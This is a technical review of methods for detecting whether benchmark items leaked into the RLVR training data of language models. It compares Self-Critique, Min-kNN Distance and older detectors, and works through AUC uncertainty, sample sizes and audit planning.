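On RL-MIA, detectors that predate RLVR score close to chance. Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance, both designed for RLVR, mostly reach AUCs between 0.6 and 0.8 in the papers that introduced them. Both are based on the idea that training on a question makes the model's answers to it more alike. But when the Min-kNN Distance researchers reran Self-Critique on the logic puzzles, its AUCs were close to 0.5, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

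### How Self-Critique works

Self-Critique uses token entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token. At position t it is

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v that could come next

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one token is almost certain, it is close to 0.

Since low entropy also occurs on clean items, Tao and colleagues test whether the model can leave its first line of reasoning when asked to:

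1. The model answers the question, always taking the most probable token. The detector records the entropy at each token, which gives a sequence E₁.
2. The model receives the question again, together with its first answer, a note that this answer may or may not be correct, and a request for a different line of reasoning. The entropies of the new answer form a second sequence, E₂.
3. The detector compares the two sequences. A high score points to a leak.

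The score is

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer)

where cos is the cosine similarity: multiply the two sequences position by position, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the sum of squares of each sequence. The shorter sequence gets zeros at the end so that both have the same length. Entropies are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

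Real answers have hundreds of tokens, but this example uses answers of four and five. Suppose their entropies are E₁ = (1, 0, 2, 0) and E₂ = (1, 0, 2, 0, 1). The dot product is 5 and the norms are √5 and √6, so the cosine is 0.91. Multiplying it by the length ratio, 4/5, gives a score of 0.73. If E₂ is instead (0, 2, 1, 0, 2), the cosine is 0.30 and the score is 0.24.

The comparison depends heavily on position. If the second answer began with one extra word and then repeated the first, its entropies might be (0, 1, 0, 2, 0), and the score would be 0 even though the reasoning hadn't changed. The score drops less in real answers, where the uncertain tokens are less isolated, but the detector can still miss a repeated argument that starts a few words later.

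Self-Critique takes little compute, since it needs only two answers per item. It also needs token probabilities, but not for the whole vocabulary. With only the three most probable tokens at each position, its AUC on AIME 2025 was 0.70 instead of 0.72.

The detector needs the first answer to work. When Tao and colleagues left it out and only told the model to use a technique it would normally avoid, the AUC fell to about chance. They explain that the model can then take any approach, so the detector compares two arbitrary lines of reasoning. The exact wording of the request matters much less. Across the original and five rewordings, the AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.76 on AIME 2025 and from 0.63 to 0.70 on Knights and Knaves.

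### Self-Critique's scores on RL-MIA

Tao and colleagues compared Self-Critique with the five older detectors and with two simpler entropy methods of their own. Entropy-Temp samples several answers at random, as CDD does, and Entropy-Noise puts unrelated text in front of the question, as Recall does. Both then look at entropy instead of edit distance or likelihood. The AUCs for the two main models were:

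| Model and source | Best older detector | Entropy-Temp | Entropy-Noise | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SAT | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
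| Knights and Knaves | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| SAT | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique averages 0.70 with Qwen and 0.64 with DeepSeek-Math. The older detectors average between 0.42 and 0.59, and the best of them with both models is Recall. (The table flatters them a little, because it picks the best of five in each row.)

Self-Critique has the highest AUC in six of the eight rows. On SAT with Qwen, both of the simpler entropy methods beat it, and Entropy-Noise reaches 0.77, the highest AUC in the table. But on SAT with DeepSeek-Math, Entropy-Noise drops to 0.45. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the method's random text, which has little effect on some models but disrupts others. An auditor couldn't tell in advance how the text would affect a given model, so Self-Critique's steadier scores are more useful than an occasional high score from Entropy-Noise.

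Results on other models are similar. Self-Critique scored 0.76 and 0.72 on the two AIME sets with Qwen2.5-7B-Math, and 0.61 and 0.62 on the two kinds of puzzle with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's headline improvement of up to 30% is the relative increase in average AUC on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, from 0.57 to 0.74. Since guessing already gives 0.5, the absolute difference of 0.17 is easier to interpret.

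The choice of training algorithm made almost no difference. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Knights and Knaves, Self-Critique scored 0.61 under both PPO and GRPO and 0.60 under DAPO. It ranked first each time, but beat the better of the two simpler entropy methods by only 0.01 or 0.02, so asking for a second answer added very little on this smaller model.

Tao and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after four kinds of training on human preferences instead of automatically checked rewards. Self-Critique scored between 0.62 and 0.70, while no other detector exceeded 0.60. Answers therefore seem to narrow even without a right-or-wrong reward.

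### Why the older detectors do badly

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives evidence that RLVR leaves a trace that a detector could find. It compares supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on MATH-500, using Qwen2-7B. After RLVR, accuracy was 17.0% on leaked items and 8.8% on clean ones, and the gap had grown from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). Yet the probability of the published solution barely reflected the leak, and two likelihood detectors that rely on it, one of them Min-K% Prob, improved far less than they did after supervised fine-tuning.

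Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of detectors in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on some problems from the MATH test set and kept others as clean items. Thirteen versions of older methods, including some that score the model's own answers, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65.

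The paper's own method, DIBA, had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84 on the same models. It compares the trained model with the version from before RLVR, measuring how much more often the answers are correct and how far the token probabilities have moved. DIBA requires that earlier version and labelled items for training a classifier, which give it a large advantage over Self-Critique. Its high AUCs still show that contamination left traces that the older methods missed.

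Liu, Zhang and colleagues also divided the problems by how often the model solved them:

| Problems | AUC of DIBA |
|---|---|
| Solved every time, before and after RLVR | 0.49–0.55 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

The pattern fits how GRPO works, since GRPO makes no update when the answers are all correct or all wrong. The model learned most from the problems in the last row, and those leaks were by far the easiest to detect. RL-MIA's AUCs combine all three groups, so a score of 0.65 could mean that a detector does moderately well on every item or very well on the few that the model learned from.

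### A possible error in the older detectors' scores

Some of the low AUCs may arise because perplexity and Min-K% Prob both depend on token probabilities, and most tokens in an answer from a model trained with RLVR are nearly certain. These tokens add almost nothing to the average loss, which determines perplexity. The average comes mainly from a few uncertain tokens, which are the ones Min-K% Prob averages. The two detectors should therefore rank the items in nearly the same order and get nearly the same AUC.

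In the published results, the AUCs for perplexity and Min-K% Prob usually add up to about 1. On RL-MIA's SAT puzzles with DeepSeek-Math, they were 0.64 for perplexity and 0.35 for Min-K% Prob. Zhang, Yue and colleagues report 0.72 and 0.28 for one released model, and Gwak and colleagues report 0.68 and 0.32 for another. The AUCs would add up to 1 if one detector ranked the items in exactly the reverse order of the other. Most likely, the evaluations count one of the two scores the wrong way round, but the AUCs alone don't show which one.

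Correcting the sign would change little on most of RL-MIA, where both AUCs are near 0.5. On the SAT puzzles with DeepSeek-Math, however, either both detectors would score about 0.65, level with Self-Critique, or both would score about 0.35. Min-K%++ has the most extreme result, an AUC of 0.31 on SAT with Qwen. Reversing it would give 0.69, slightly more than Self-Critique's 0.67. But nobody can use a detector if they need the labels to learn its direction. The same combination of detector, model and puzzle also scored 0.52 in the experiments of Zhang, Yue and colleagues.

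### How Min-kNN Distance works

Self-Critique compares two answers. Min-kNN Distance compares many, and needs only their text:

1. The model answers the same question 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For every pair of answers, the detector counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the longer answer.
3. For each answer, it keeps only the distance to the most similar other answer, called the nearest-neighbour distance.
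4. It averages the ten smallest of these 32 distances. A low result points to a leak.

In symbols, with the nearest-neighbour distances sorted from smallest to largest as NN₍₁₎, NN₍₂₎, …, the score is

Min-kNN = (NN₍₁₎ + … + NN₍ₖ₎) / k, with k = 10

The nearest-neighbour step allows for a model that regularly uses more than one method. Suppose the model gives four answers, A, B, C and D. A and B use algebra and differ by 0.1. C and D try out cases and differ by 0.3. Every other pair differs by 0.8. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so if the detector averages the two smallest, the score is 0.1. An average over all six pairs would be 0.6, which would not show that the answers form two groups of similar solutions.

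This situation is common after RLVR. When Zhang, Yue and colleagues grouped a trained model's answers by their reasoning, they found two to four stable groups for most training problems. About 45% of the training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of problems from outside the training data. CDD may miss such cases because it compares every sample with one reference answer. If most samples use a different method from the reference, they look unlike it even when they are similar to each other.

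*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing to updates that continue after the model can reliably solve a problem. These updates can't add much ability, but they still shift probability towards the answers the model already favours. This would help a detector, because a leaked item could keep leaving a trace after accuracy on it stops rising. Under GRPO, though, the updates stop once every sampled answer is correct.

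Min-kNN Distance is slower than Self-Critique. Zhang, Yue and colleagues measured 6.65 seconds per item for 32 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.22 seconds for Self-Critique. Generating fewer answers saves time but lowers the AUC. Making the sampling more random raises the AUC, because a model that always picks very probable tokens gives similar answers each time, whatever the question.

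### Min-kNN Distance on released models

On the four puzzle models, Min-kNN Distance scored 0.80 and 0.68 on Knights and Knaves (with DeepSeek-Math and Qwen) and 0.68 and 0.57 on SAT (in the same order). Zhang, Yue and colleagues also tested four released models whose developers had published their reinforcement learning data:

| Released model | Perplexity | Self-Critique | Min-kNN Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
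| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

These models are more realistic than the puzzle models, and two of them are much larger. But the labels are weaker, because the leaked and clean items come from different sources. The leaked items are 300 problems from each model's training data. The 300 clean items are the same for all four models and come from five benchmarks: 100 from BeyondAIME, 100 from Omni-Math, 40 from MATH-500 and 30 each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Zhang, Yue and colleagues checked that no clean item appears in any of the four training sets.

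All but 40 of the clean problems are therefore at the level of hard competitions. If the training problems are easier on average, the model will probably give more uniform answers to them even if it never trained on them. Min-kNN Distance would then get a high AUC by separating easy problems from hard ones. The perplexity results add to this suspicion, since perplexity reaches 0.72 on two of these models but never more than 0.59 on the puzzles. The paper reports neither a blind baseline nor the AUC on each model before RLVR.

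Zhang, Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the 300 training problems for DAPO-Qwen-32B, and the AUC of Min-kNN Distance fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The detector therefore doesn't need the exact wording of the training question, which is useful because real leaks are often reworded. But a paraphrase is as hard as the original, so a detector that responded to difficulty instead of contamination would also pass this test.

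The same question applies to two further results. Min-kNN Distance scored 0.76 on OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned from answers written by a model trained with RLVR. On Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the method scored 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code. Detection is probably harder for code because a program can be correct in many different ways.

The puzzles give better evidence because the leaked and clean ones are of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance's strongest result is an AUC of 0.80 with DeepSeek-Math, provided that the clean puzzles have the same number of people and the same kinds of statements as the leaked ones.

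### Why do the two groups disagree about Self-Critique?

Both groups tested Self-Critique on the same two kinds of puzzle with the same two models, and got very different AUCs:

| Model and puzzle | Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Self-Critique, Zhang, Yue and colleagues | Min-kNN Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-Math, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
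| Qwen, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-Math, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The scores for Min-kNN Distance come from the models that Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained. Nobody has published scores for it on the models that Tao and colleagues trained.

Sampling error can explain part of the gap. An AUC based on 50 leaked and 50 clean puzzles can easily be off by 0.1, so the difference of 0.09 on Knights and Knaves with DeepSeek-Math may be due to chance. But all four differences are in the same direction and average 0.16, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

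The two groups also trained their models separately. Zhang, Yue and colleagues copied the published settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the eight answers per question. But two reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can turn out differently, because each model trains on answers it samples at random. Training length may also have differed, as neither paper states the number of training steps for these models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that DIBA was near chance early in training and improved as the model pulled ahead on the training problems, so a shorter run could leave much less to detect.

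A third group has shown how much depends on the model. Gwak and colleagues trained two other models, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and LIMR, on the puzzles from RL-MIA. Both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had already gone through reinforcement learning on different mathematics problems. They ran Self-Critique after each of two passes through the training data:

| Model | Knights and Knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|
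| Eurus | 0.66, then 0.62 | 0.58, then 0.60 |
| LIMR | 0.46, then 0.52 | 0.53, then 0.48 |

Self-Critique did almost as well with Eurus as Tao and colleagues had found, but with LIMR it did no better than in the experiments of Zhang, Yue and colleagues. The puzzles and the detector were the same, so apart from sampling error, the difference must come from the models. Even the better results are of limited practical use, because with Eurus, where the AUC was 0.66, the detector caught 23% of leaked puzzles at a false positive rate of 5%.

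Weak training can't fully explain Self-Critique's score of 0.54 on the DeepSeek-Math model, though, because Min-kNN Distance scored 0.80 on the same model. If the leaked and clean puzzles match, the model's answers must contain a clear trace of the leak that Self-Critique did not detect. A model could well give 32 very similar answers when asked the question normally and still change its approach when asked to. Gwak and colleagues saw a comparable result with LIMR, where their own detector, which uses internal activations, scored about 0.8 on the same puzzles.

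The choice of leaked puzzles is another possible explanation, because each paper's main text describes it differently from the appendix. But the two appendices list identical puzzle splits, so according to the appendices, the two groups used the same design.

The two groups may still have run the experiment differently. One could have tested the injected puzzles and the other a sample of ordinary training puzzles, which the model may have seen less often. They may also have generated different clean puzzles. Treating leaked puzzles as clean would be the worst mistake, but Min-kNN Distance could hardly have reached 0.80 if the supposedly clean puzzles had leaked too.

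The older detectors' AUCs also suggest that the models or the puzzles differed between the two papers. Across the five older detectors and the four combinations of model and puzzle, the AUCs differ by 0.08 on average, and by as much as 0.21 for Min-K%++ (on SAT with Qwen) and 0.20 for perplexity (on SAT with DeepSeek-Math). A fault in how Zhang, Yue and colleagues ran Self-Critique wouldn't explain these differences. But Self-Critique's AUC was lower in the second paper in all four combinations, while the older detectors' AUCs were higher in 11 of the 20 comparisons and lower in only six, so something may have affected Self-Critique in particular.

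One candidate is the limit of 1,024 tokens that Zhang, Yue and colleagues put on every answer. If both of a puzzle's answers reach this limit, they have the same length, so their length ratio is 1 whether or not the puzzle leaked. Self-Critique can then use only the other part of its two-part score, and that part can't include anything the model would have written past the limit. How much this matters depends on how many answers reached the limit, which the paper doesn't report.

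By default, Zhang, Yue and colleagues also sample answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7). Tao and colleagues found that Self-Critique works best when the model always picks the most probable token for both answers. Zhang, Yue and colleagues may have turned the randomness off for Self-Critique, since they write that their baselines follow the original set-up, but they don't say so explicitly.

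Their version of the detector worked to some extent. It scored 0.75 on the mathematics problems for the Nemotron model and 0.65 on OpenR1-Distill-7B, though the caveat about different sources applies here as it does to Min-kNN Distance.

The two groups' results probably differ because of a mixture of different models, different answer settings and some luck, but the published details don't show how much each contributed. Exchanging models would help the groups separate these causes. If Self-Critique scored an AUC of about 0.65 on the original models under both groups' settings, the difference would come from the training or the puzzles. If the AUC fell to about 0.5 when answers were cut at 1,024 tokens, the cap would be the cause. Until then, 0.63 to 0.67 is better read as what Self-Critique can achieve on some models than as what an auditor should expect on a new one.

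### Public benchmarks against puzzles

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, Self-Critique did about equally well on AIME and the puzzles, with AUCs averaging 0.68 and 0.66 over the two main models. The results also show no sign that prior exposure to AIME 2024 made its leaks harder to detect. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may have seen those problems in pretraining, the AUC was 0.72 for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. With DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-7B-Math, it was higher for 2024 than for 2025.

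The AIME scores are surprisingly good, since small models may fail every attempt at most of these problems and so learn little from them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found some signal on problems that their models never solved, with AUCs of up to 0.69, but they used a stronger method and trained for up to 60 passes, whereas each AIME problem occurs only twice in RL-MIA. The models may have solved a few of the problems during training. The leaked and clean problems may also have differed from the start, or the scores may be partly luck, since each group has only 15 problems.

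Some of the other detectors failed on one kind of source but not the other. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Entropy-Temp had an AUC of 0.69 on SAT but 0.42 on AIME 2025. Prior exposure can't explain the difference, because the 2025 problems came out after the model. The problems may have been too hard for the model to learn from, or two occurrences among 46,000 other problems may have been too few. The detector may therefore be sound but too weak for realistic leaks. Researchers could test this by injecting the AIME problems more often, or by replacing them with competition problems that the model sometimes solves. If the AUC rose, the original leak was too weak for the detector to pick up. If it didn't, the detector probably depends on something specific to SAT puzzles, and a good puzzle score would be no reason to use it on a mathematics benchmark.

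Recall had the opposite pattern on Knights and Knaves. With Qwen, it scored 0.61 and 0.65 on the two AIME sets but 0.47 on these puzzles. Spillover from the 950 similar training puzzles could explain the low score, but it would have to be stronger for Knights and Knaves than for SAT, where Recall scored 0.62 even though the model also trained on hundreds of similar puzzles. The pattern disappears with DeepSeek-Math, where Recall scored 0.46 and 0.56 on AIME and 0.54 on Knights and Knaves. The failure with Qwen is weak evidence against Recall because it occurred with only one model and on one kind of puzzle.

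This comparison is still missing for Min-kNN Distance. Zhang, Yue and colleagues retrained the puzzle models but did not report results for the AIME part of RL-MIA. Apart from a separate GSM8K experiment, all their scores on public mathematics problems come from groups of items with different sources. Running Min-kNN Distance on models with injected AIME problems would show whether it can detect a competition problem when the clean items are just as hard.

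## How much can be concluded from 30 or 100 test items?

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.72 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 0.66 on 100 Knights and Knaves puzzles. With so few items, a different set of the same size and kind could have given a very different AUC, even with the same model and detector.

### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error measures how much an AUC typically varies from one random set of items to another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for it that needs only the AUC and the number of items. They wrote it for radiologists who rate images from healthy and diseased patients, but it works equally well for clean and leaked items. With an AUC of A, n₁ leaked items and n₀ clean ones, it is

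SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ estimates how often two random leaked items both score higher than the same clean item, and Q₂ estimates how often one leaked item scores higher than two clean ones. The formula includes them because the pairs share items. If one leaked item happens to get a very high score, all 15 of its pairs are ranked correctly.

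For the AIME result, Q₁ is 0.5625 and Q₂ is 0.6028, so

SE = √[(0.2016 + 14 × 0.0441 + 14 × 0.0844) / 225] ≈ 0.094

The 95% interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.54 to 0.90. Because the pairs share items, the 225 pairs carry only about as much information as 23 independent pairs. For the puzzles, with 50 items in each group, the standard error is 0.054 and the interval is about 0.55 to 0.77.

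Both intervals exclude 0.5, but the AIME interval only barely does. On 30 items, the score of a detector that guesses has a standard error of 0.107 and exceeds 0.64 about one time in ten. The highest score among five independent guessing detectors would average about 0.62. The best of the five older detectors scored 0.61 and 0.65 on the two AIME sets with Qwen, so those scores are no evidence that it works.

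Averages over several sources are more reliable. With Qwen, Self-Critique averages about 0.7 over the four sources, with a standard error of roughly 0.04 and an interval of 0.62 to 0.77. If the leaked and clean groups match, that result is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of items.

Tao and colleagues calculated intervals for the SAT puzzles by another method, the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new samples from the original puzzles, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUC each time. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the interval. It nearly always agrees with the formula:

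| Detector and model | AUC | Interval from the formula | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique, Qwen | 0.67 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Self-Critique, DeepSeek-Math | 0.67 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.55–0.77 |
| Entropy-Noise, Qwen | 0.77 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Entropy-Noise, DeepSeek-Math | 0.45 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.33–0.56 |
| CDD, DeepSeek-Math | 0.50 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.46–0.54 |

CDD is the exception, probably because many puzzles have tied scores. If the model produced no near-copies for most puzzles, those puzzles all got the same score, and the AUC stays close to 0.5 whichever puzzles are sampled.

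The intervals show that Self-Critique beats guessing on SAT with both models. With DeepSeek-Math, its interval overlaps almost completely with those for perplexity (0.52 to 0.75) and Recall (0.50 to 0.74), although Tao and colleagues write that Self-Critique's intervals "consistently surpass" those of the likelihood-based methods.

Ranking two detectors takes many more items than showing that one of them works. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 requires 652 items in each group for each detector, if the detectors are tested on separate items. A paired comparison needs fewer, because both detectors are tested on the same easy and hard cases. All the detectors in RL-MIA score the same puzzles, so Tao and colleagues could have bootstrapped the difference between two AUCs, but they report only a separate interval for each one.

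### The number of puzzles is a choice

Nobody can add to AIME's 30 problems a year, but a puzzle generator can supply thousands. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. For an AUC of 0.66, the formula gives:

| Leaked items | Clean items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0.100 | 0.46–0.86 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.054 | 0.55–0.77 |
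| 50 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.58–0.74 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.027 | 0.61–0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.64–0.68 |

The model doesn't train on clean puzzles, so adding more is easy, but it helps only a little while there are just 50 leaked ones. Injecting 500 leaked puzzles alongside RL-MIA's 950 ordinary ones would raise the leaked share from 5% to about a third. To keep the share at 5%, the researchers would need 9,500 ordinary puzzles and a longer, more expensive training run, but the interval would narrow to about 0.63–0.69.

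A larger sample narrows the interval. On RL-MIA's GSM8K set, which has 1,319 items, Self-Critique's AUC is only 0.59, but the interval is 0.56 to 0.62. That is much stronger evidence of some signal than an AUC of 0.72 on 30 problems, even though the signal is weaker.

### Variation between training runs

Both methods treat the trained model as fixed. *JUMP* (2026), which tests a detector on 1,000 leaked and 1,000 clean items per subject area, notes that its bootstrap intervals cover only the uncertainty from the finite set of items. If the researchers trained the model again, the AUC could change by more than the interval suggests.

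*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) measured this variation. Its detector takes the tokens to which a fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability and counts how many were even less likely before fine-tuning. Jawad, Xiao and Wu fine-tuned a small Qwen model on clinical notes three times, keeping the same leaked and clean notes and changing only the random seed.

| Detector | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
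|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Likelihood ratio to the original model | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| Loss | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.742 |

The bootstrap standard deviation of each AUC was 0.002 to 0.003, but a new seed lowered each AUC by about 0.06. The detectors stayed in the same order, as did two further methods that Jawad and colleagues tested. A comparison of detectors on one model may therefore be more reliable than the AUCs.

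The AUCs from the three runs, 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827, have a standard deviation of 0.033. This is only a rough estimate of training variation because it comes from three runs, and they used supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning varied as much, training variation would matter more than the choice of puzzles once each group had about 140 puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the interval for an AUC of 0.66 would be about 0.59 to 0.73 with training variation included, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 without it. At that size, a second training run would be more useful than another thousand puzzles.

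Reinforcement learning may well vary more, since each model trains on answers it sampled at random. On the logic puzzles, Tao and colleagues' Self-Critique results differ from those of Zhang, Yue and colleagues by 0.16 on average, about four times the standard error expected from the choice of puzzles alone. Neither group trained the same model several times, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from differences between training runs.

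Few researchers train models with several seeds, because training is expensive. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a recent benchmark for membership inference, uses a single seed and notes that none of the works it compares reports results for more than one. Its intervals come from 2,000 resamples of the items, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

### F1 scores, cut-offs and directions

Half of the items in each RL-MIA test leaked (almost exactly half for GSM8K), so a detector that flags every item gets an F1 of 0.67. Across the two main models and four sources, Tao and colleagues report 56 F1 scores for detectors other than Self-Critique. Ten of these scores are 0.67, and for six of those ten the AUC is below 0.5.

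This is probably a result of the Youden threshold, which maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That difference is zero if a detector flags everything, since both rates are 1, and also if it flags nothing, since both are 0. If the detector ranks the items no better than chance, few cut-offs do better than these two extremes, and sometimes none does. With Qwen, Min-K%++ has an F1 of 0.67 on Knights and Knaves and 0.00 on SAT, probably because the first cut-off flagged every puzzle and the second flagged no items. If so, the F1 scores don't show which result is better.

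F1 and AUC can rank two methods in opposite orders. On SAT with DeepSeek-Math, Min-K% Prob has a higher F1 than Self-Critique (0.69 vs. 0.66) but a much lower AUC (0.35 vs. 0.67).

Choosing the cut-off using the test labels also makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector assigns random scores to 15 leaked and 15 clean items, and researchers pick the cut-off that works best on those items. On average, the true positive rate will exceed the false positive rate by 0.20, so the detector will seem to classify 60% of the items correctly. With 50 items in each group, the figure is 56%. Tao and colleagues describe no separate items for choosing the cut-off. The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off.

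Researchers can still inflate the AUC by choosing a detector's direction after seeing the results. If they reverse a detector whenever its AUC falls below 0.5, one that guesses at random will average 0.59 on 30 items and 0.55 on 100. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.31 on SAT puzzles with Qwen, with a bootstrap interval of 0.21 to 0.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But it scored 0.49 on the same kind of puzzle with DeepSeek-Math, so a direction learned on Qwen would have been useless there.

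Reporting only the best prompt wording can also inflate a result. Doing so would have raised Self-Critique's AUC on Knights and Knaves from 0.66 to 0.70, but Tao and colleagues report all six wordings they tried. Shihab and colleagues choose each detector's direction and settings on one group of items and test it on another. Splitting 30 AIME problems this way would leave very few for the test, but a puzzle generator can always supply more items.

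### One item or a whole benchmark?

Even an AUC known to be exactly 0.66 is too low for judging single items. Suppose 100 items of a 1,000-item benchmark leaked, and the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A cut-off that flags 5% of clean items will flag 45 of them and only about 14 leaked ones, so about three quarters of the flagged items will be clean.

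Whether any of the benchmark leaked at all is a different question. Braun, following earlier work by Maini and colleagues, points out that this is much easier to answer, because weak signals from each item can add up over a whole dataset. An auditor can compare the average score of the benchmark's items with that of clean items, and averaging largely cancels out random differences between items.

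Shihab and colleagues give a formula for how many items such an audit needs. It uses two quantities:

- α is the share of the benchmark's items that leaked.
- e, the detector's efficacy, is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores.

If a share α leaked, the benchmark's average score shifts by αe standard deviations. The random error in an average of m items is 1/√m. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor reports a leak only if the average is at least 1.645 of these errors above the clean average. For an 80% chance of passing that cut-off, the true shift has to be another 0.841 errors larger. Together these make 2.486, so αe√m must equal 2.486, which gives

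m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.66 corresponds to an e of about 0.58. The audit would then need about 18 items if every item had leaked, but about 1,800 if only a tenth had, because a tenfold drop in the leaked fraction α multiplies the required number of items m by a hundred.

The formula also gives the smallest leak that an audit of a particular benchmark could reliably find with such a detector:

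| Benchmark | Items | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| One year of AIME | 30 | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 19% |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 12% |

An audit of AIME that finds nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that a third of the problems had not leaked. The ZebraLogic leak in Olmo 3 covered about half of the benchmark and would be much easier to find. If a detector did as well on these puzzles, an audit would need only about 74 of the 1,000.

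These figures assume that the auditor already knows the average score of clean items. In practice the auditor has to estimate it from n₀ clean items, and the effective number of items becomes

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With 50 clean items, m_eff stays below 50 however large the benchmark is. A detector with an AUC of 0.66 could then detect a leak only if it covered more than about 60% of the benchmark. To detect a leak covering a tenth of it, the auditor would need about 3,600 benchmark items and 3,600 matching clean ones. Getting that many items is easy with generated puzzles but almost impossible with a competition like AIME.

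### Where the planning formula fails

The AUC alone doesn't determine e. A detector could recognise 32% of leaked items, raise their scores by ten standard deviations, and treat the rest exactly like clean items. Its AUC would be about 0.66 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.5), but its e would be 3.2 instead of 0.58. If a tenth of the items leaked, the formula would give a required test size of 60 items instead of 1,800.

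But a random sample of 60 items would contain only about two that this detector detects, and 14% of samples would contain none. The chance of finding the leak is then about 64%, not the intended 80%. The formula assumes the average score follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples but can be poor for small ones.

Shihab and colleagues found a similar shortfall in real audits. They trained six small models further on a random half of 1,400 texts from either Wikipedia or news articles, which gave 12 audits. Nine passed their validity checks. For a leak of 20%, the formula prescribed between 14 and 72 items, and all nine audits missed the 80% target. The chance of detection was between 61% and 74% in eight of them and 1% in the ninth, where the detector they had chosen on the first set of items didn't work on new ones.

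Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-shaped approximation and the cautious significance test they used caused the shortfall, but they didn't test the two separately. An inaccurate estimate of e doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the formula also fell short in an earlier round of audits, where e changed little between the two sets of items.

Their remedy is to simulate the audit before running it:

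1. Take real scores from some of the leaked and clean items, and build many imaginary audits with the chosen share of leaked items.
2. Run the actual significance test on each, and find the smallest number of items that detects the leak at least 80% of the time, with a margin for error.
3. Check that number on items not used so far. If it is too small, try 1.5 times and then twice as many.

If no number of items is large enough, the method gives no recommendation, as happened in the audit where the formula led to a 1% chance of detection. In the other eight audits, it recommended 30 to 120 items, which gave a 78.5% to 92% chance of detection. The chance reached 80% in six of the eight. The drawback is that the recommended audits were typically 1.36 times the size that turned out to be necessary.

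The detectors in these audits had an e between 1.7 and 3.5, much stronger than those on RL-MIA, so the formula gave a small number of items. The estimate of 18 items for a detector with an e of 0.58 is probably too low for the same reason. The estimate of 1,800 should be more reliable, since averages over so many items are close to bell-shaped. Nobody has yet tested the formula or the simulation on models trained with RLVR.

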